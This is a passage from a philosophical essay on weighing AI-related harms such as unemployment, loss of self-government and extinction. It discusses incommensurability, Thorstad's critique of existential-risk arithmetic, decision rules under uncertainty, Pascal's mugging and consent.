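Ruth Chang replies that the options in a hard choice can still be compared. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and it seems wrong to call them exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors from that one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. It would be strange if one small improvement made the comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Someone whose options are on a par can choose either and commit to it.

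Chang's reply defends the choice, but it doesn't make an expected loss calculable, because that requires a number for how much worse one harm is than another, and "on a par" doesn't provide one. The commitment also matters, because choices that are reasonable separately can add up to a loss. Suppose the town swaps its council for the AI system and the money, and later gives up the money to get back a council with fewer powers. Neither swap may be a mistake on its own, but the town ends up with a weaker council than it started with. A society could lose control of its affairs through a series of such trades.

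Krook's claim that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy gives autonomy absolute priority over other values. This is a way of comparing them, so the claim is not about incommensurability. James Griffin calls this kind of priority "trumping", where even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. It is hard to believe that autonomy has this priority, since compulsory seat belts take away a little freedom and save many lives. Griffin also describes a weaker priority, where *enough* of one value outweighs any amount of another. Applied to autonomy, it would permit compulsory seat belts but could still rule out the AI-run world.

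A value can be irreplaceable without being incommensurable. Scripter's argument implies that a trucker can't replace the meaning he loses with his work. Even if that is true, self-driving lorries could still be clearly worth having if they prevented thousands of deaths.

Incommensurability and absolute priority have very different implications for exploitation. Suppose a data labeller would be one point more satisfied in an unfairly paid job than with no job. The job gives a higher WELLBY total. If dignity has absolute priority over income, the government should abolish the job even if she wants to keep it. If dignity and income are incommensurable, she can reasonably take the job or refuse it, and her employer can't claim that her gain cancels the unfairness. Incommensurability seems closer to the truth, because it explains how we can object to the employer's terms without objecting to her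 decision. But it also means there may be no general answer to whether exploitation is worse than unemployment.

### People who do not yet exist

Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone shows how much the result depends on whose lives we count. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second would kill 82 million more. If we count only those deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild. If we also count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the difference between the two wars is over a million times the difference between peace and the first war.

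Many people reject that last step. They think we have a moral duty to benefit people, but not to create more of them, so only effects on people who will exist anyway matter. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* similarly denies that it would be a catastrophe if 10⁵⁸ digital people never came to exist, but says we should care about extinction because we and everyone we know would die.

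The problem with this view is that large changes also affect who is born. If AI changed where people worked and whom they met, they would have different children, and after a century or two hardly anyone alive would have existed without those changes. A generation born under a permanent AI dictatorship couldn't complain that the dictatorship had made them worse off, however miserable they were. One fix is to count the misery of future people but not the happiness of people who never exist. This fits many people's intuitions, but it is hard to explain why only the misery should count.

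In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but disputes the calculations. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶). That works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years, all of which humanity must survive. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk below two in a million per century. Ord puts the risk this century at about one in six, so the seemingly tiny reduction would require people to cut the risk per century roughly 100,000-fold and keep it there for ten million centuries, nearly all of which are beyond our control.

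Thorstad's other main objection is that surviving one danger is worth less if something else will soon kill everyone. If the risk from all causes is a constant r per century, humanity can expect to complete about (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is 4 if r is 20% and 99 if r is 1%. The table uses Thorstad's assumption of 10 billion people for up to a million years. The last column compares extinction with 100 million people losing long-held jobs and, as a result, a total of 125 million years of life.

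| Whose lives count | Years of life lost in extinction | Probability of extinction at which the expected losses are equal |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 361 billion | 1 in 2,900 |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk per century | 4 trillion | 1 in 32,000 |
| Future people too, with a 1% risk per century | 99 trillion | 1 in 790,000 |
| Future people too, with no other risk | 10,000 trillion | 1 in 80 million |

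Thorstad applies both objections to a published estimate that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would save years of life for $18 to $50 each. If the overall risk is 20% per century and the programme lowers it only in the present century, each year of life would cost between $35,000 and $100,000. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argues that pessimism about humanity's survival can therefore weaken the case for spending money to protect it.

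The best reply is that the risk may be high only for now. AI that people could control might help to prevent wars and pandemics permanently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century and stays there. If the Earth remained habitable for a billion years, humanity could then expect to survive about a million more centuries, so the 1% chance alone would add about 10,000 centuries to the expected length of its future. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, and he also thinks the population could shrink well below a billion. Much of the dispute is about how much weight to give the hopeful speculation that the risk will fall.

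None of this changes the ranking of extinction above temporary unemployment, which holds even if only people alive today count. It also has little effect on how extinction compares with a permanent loss of self-government, because each later generation would suffer that loss too. If that loss took away 18% of the value of every life, it would be 18% as bad as extinction whether humanity had four centuries left or four million. Counting future people makes the most difference when we compare a permanent harm with a temporary one.

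### Deciding on weak evidence

Suppose a good study finds that AI kept 200,000 young people out of work for a year. At 0.71 points each, they lost 142,000 WELLBYs, and the true figure is unlikely to be very different. The American graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction, 1 in 30 million and 2%, put the expected loss anywhere between 67,000 and 40 billion WELLBYs. The loss from unemployment could therefore be twice as large as the expected loss from extinction, or hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

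The usual rule is to maximise expected value, which means averaging the estimates, weighted by credibility. Even at a 1% weight, the highest estimate contributes 400 million WELLBYs, so it largely determines the average. A precautionary rule requires no probabilities, since we guard against the worst outcome we can't rule out. But most options have a terrible worst case. If a government halted AI, people might die in a pandemic that an AI-designed vaccine would have stopped.

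A third rule is to choose a robust policy, one that does tolerably well under every credible assumption even if it isn't the best under any. The table compares three uses of the same budget, with invented figures for how much good each would do.

| Policy | If the risk of extinction is negligible | If the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidies | 100 | 100 |
| Alignment research | 0 | 10,000 |
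| Audits of AI systems | 60 | 4,000 |

If both cases are equally likely, research has the highest expected value, at 5,000 against 2,030 for audits. A precautionary government would also choose research, because it does the most to prevent the worst outcome. A government that wanted at least 50 units of good whichever case is true would choose audits. However, which option is robust depends on which assumptions count as credible. If the government were sure that the risk was serious, it would choose research.

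The main objection to expected value is that tiny probabilities of huge losses dominate every choice. Truthdig describes "Pascal's mugging", in which a mugger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you hand over $5. You can't be certain that he is lying, so paying may have the higher expected value. Estimates of the future population can have the same effect. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. A one in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them would be worth a trillion lives, more than any harm to people alive today.

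The problem with ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold, as some philosophers would, is that people can divide any risk into pieces small enough to ignore. A 1% risk per decade is only about 1 in 30 billion per second. A better reply is that nothing supports the mugger's threat. A 1 in 19 million chance of preventing a death is a sound basis for a road safety rule if it comes from crash records, but a poor one if somebody made it up. The objection also doesn't apply to every warning about extinction. A chance of 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and nobody would call it Pascal's mugging if a surgeon mentioned a risk of that size.

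### Who bears the harm, and who agreed to it

A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose AI raises everyone's satisfaction by 0.01 points for a year, which nobody would notice, but lowers it by 3 points for 20 million people who lose their trade. The gains add up to 82 million WELLBYs and the losses to 60 million, so the total rises. If we count each point lost by those 20 million twice, because they end up worst off, the losses come to 120 million and the total falls. Economists often ask only whether the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the losers remain worse off if nobody pays them.

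Extinction would affect everyone, but the rewards for risking it would not be equal. A shareholder in an AI company and a farmer in Bolivia might face the same 1% chance of death, but the shareholder might gain a fortune while the farmer gets only slightly better weather forecasts.

The farmer also never agreed to the risk. A patient can accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation, but a surgeon may not operate on a passer-by without asking, even if the operation would probably do him good. Jones calculates how much risk people would accept in return for growth, which is not the same as asking them. Asking everyone would be impossible, and power stations and airlines also impose some risk on strangers, so societies usually rely on substitutes for consent, such as laws passed by elected governments and compensation for victims. These work badly for extinction, because one country's voters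 can't authorise a risk to everyone else, and nobody would be left to compensate.

People may consent to the other harms in ways that do little to show that the harms are acceptable. A data labeller may agree to her wages only because she has no better offer. People who let AI make their decisions may agree freely to each step without agreeing to the result. They also can't consent on behalf of their grandchildren, who might inherit the arrangement with no way to end it.
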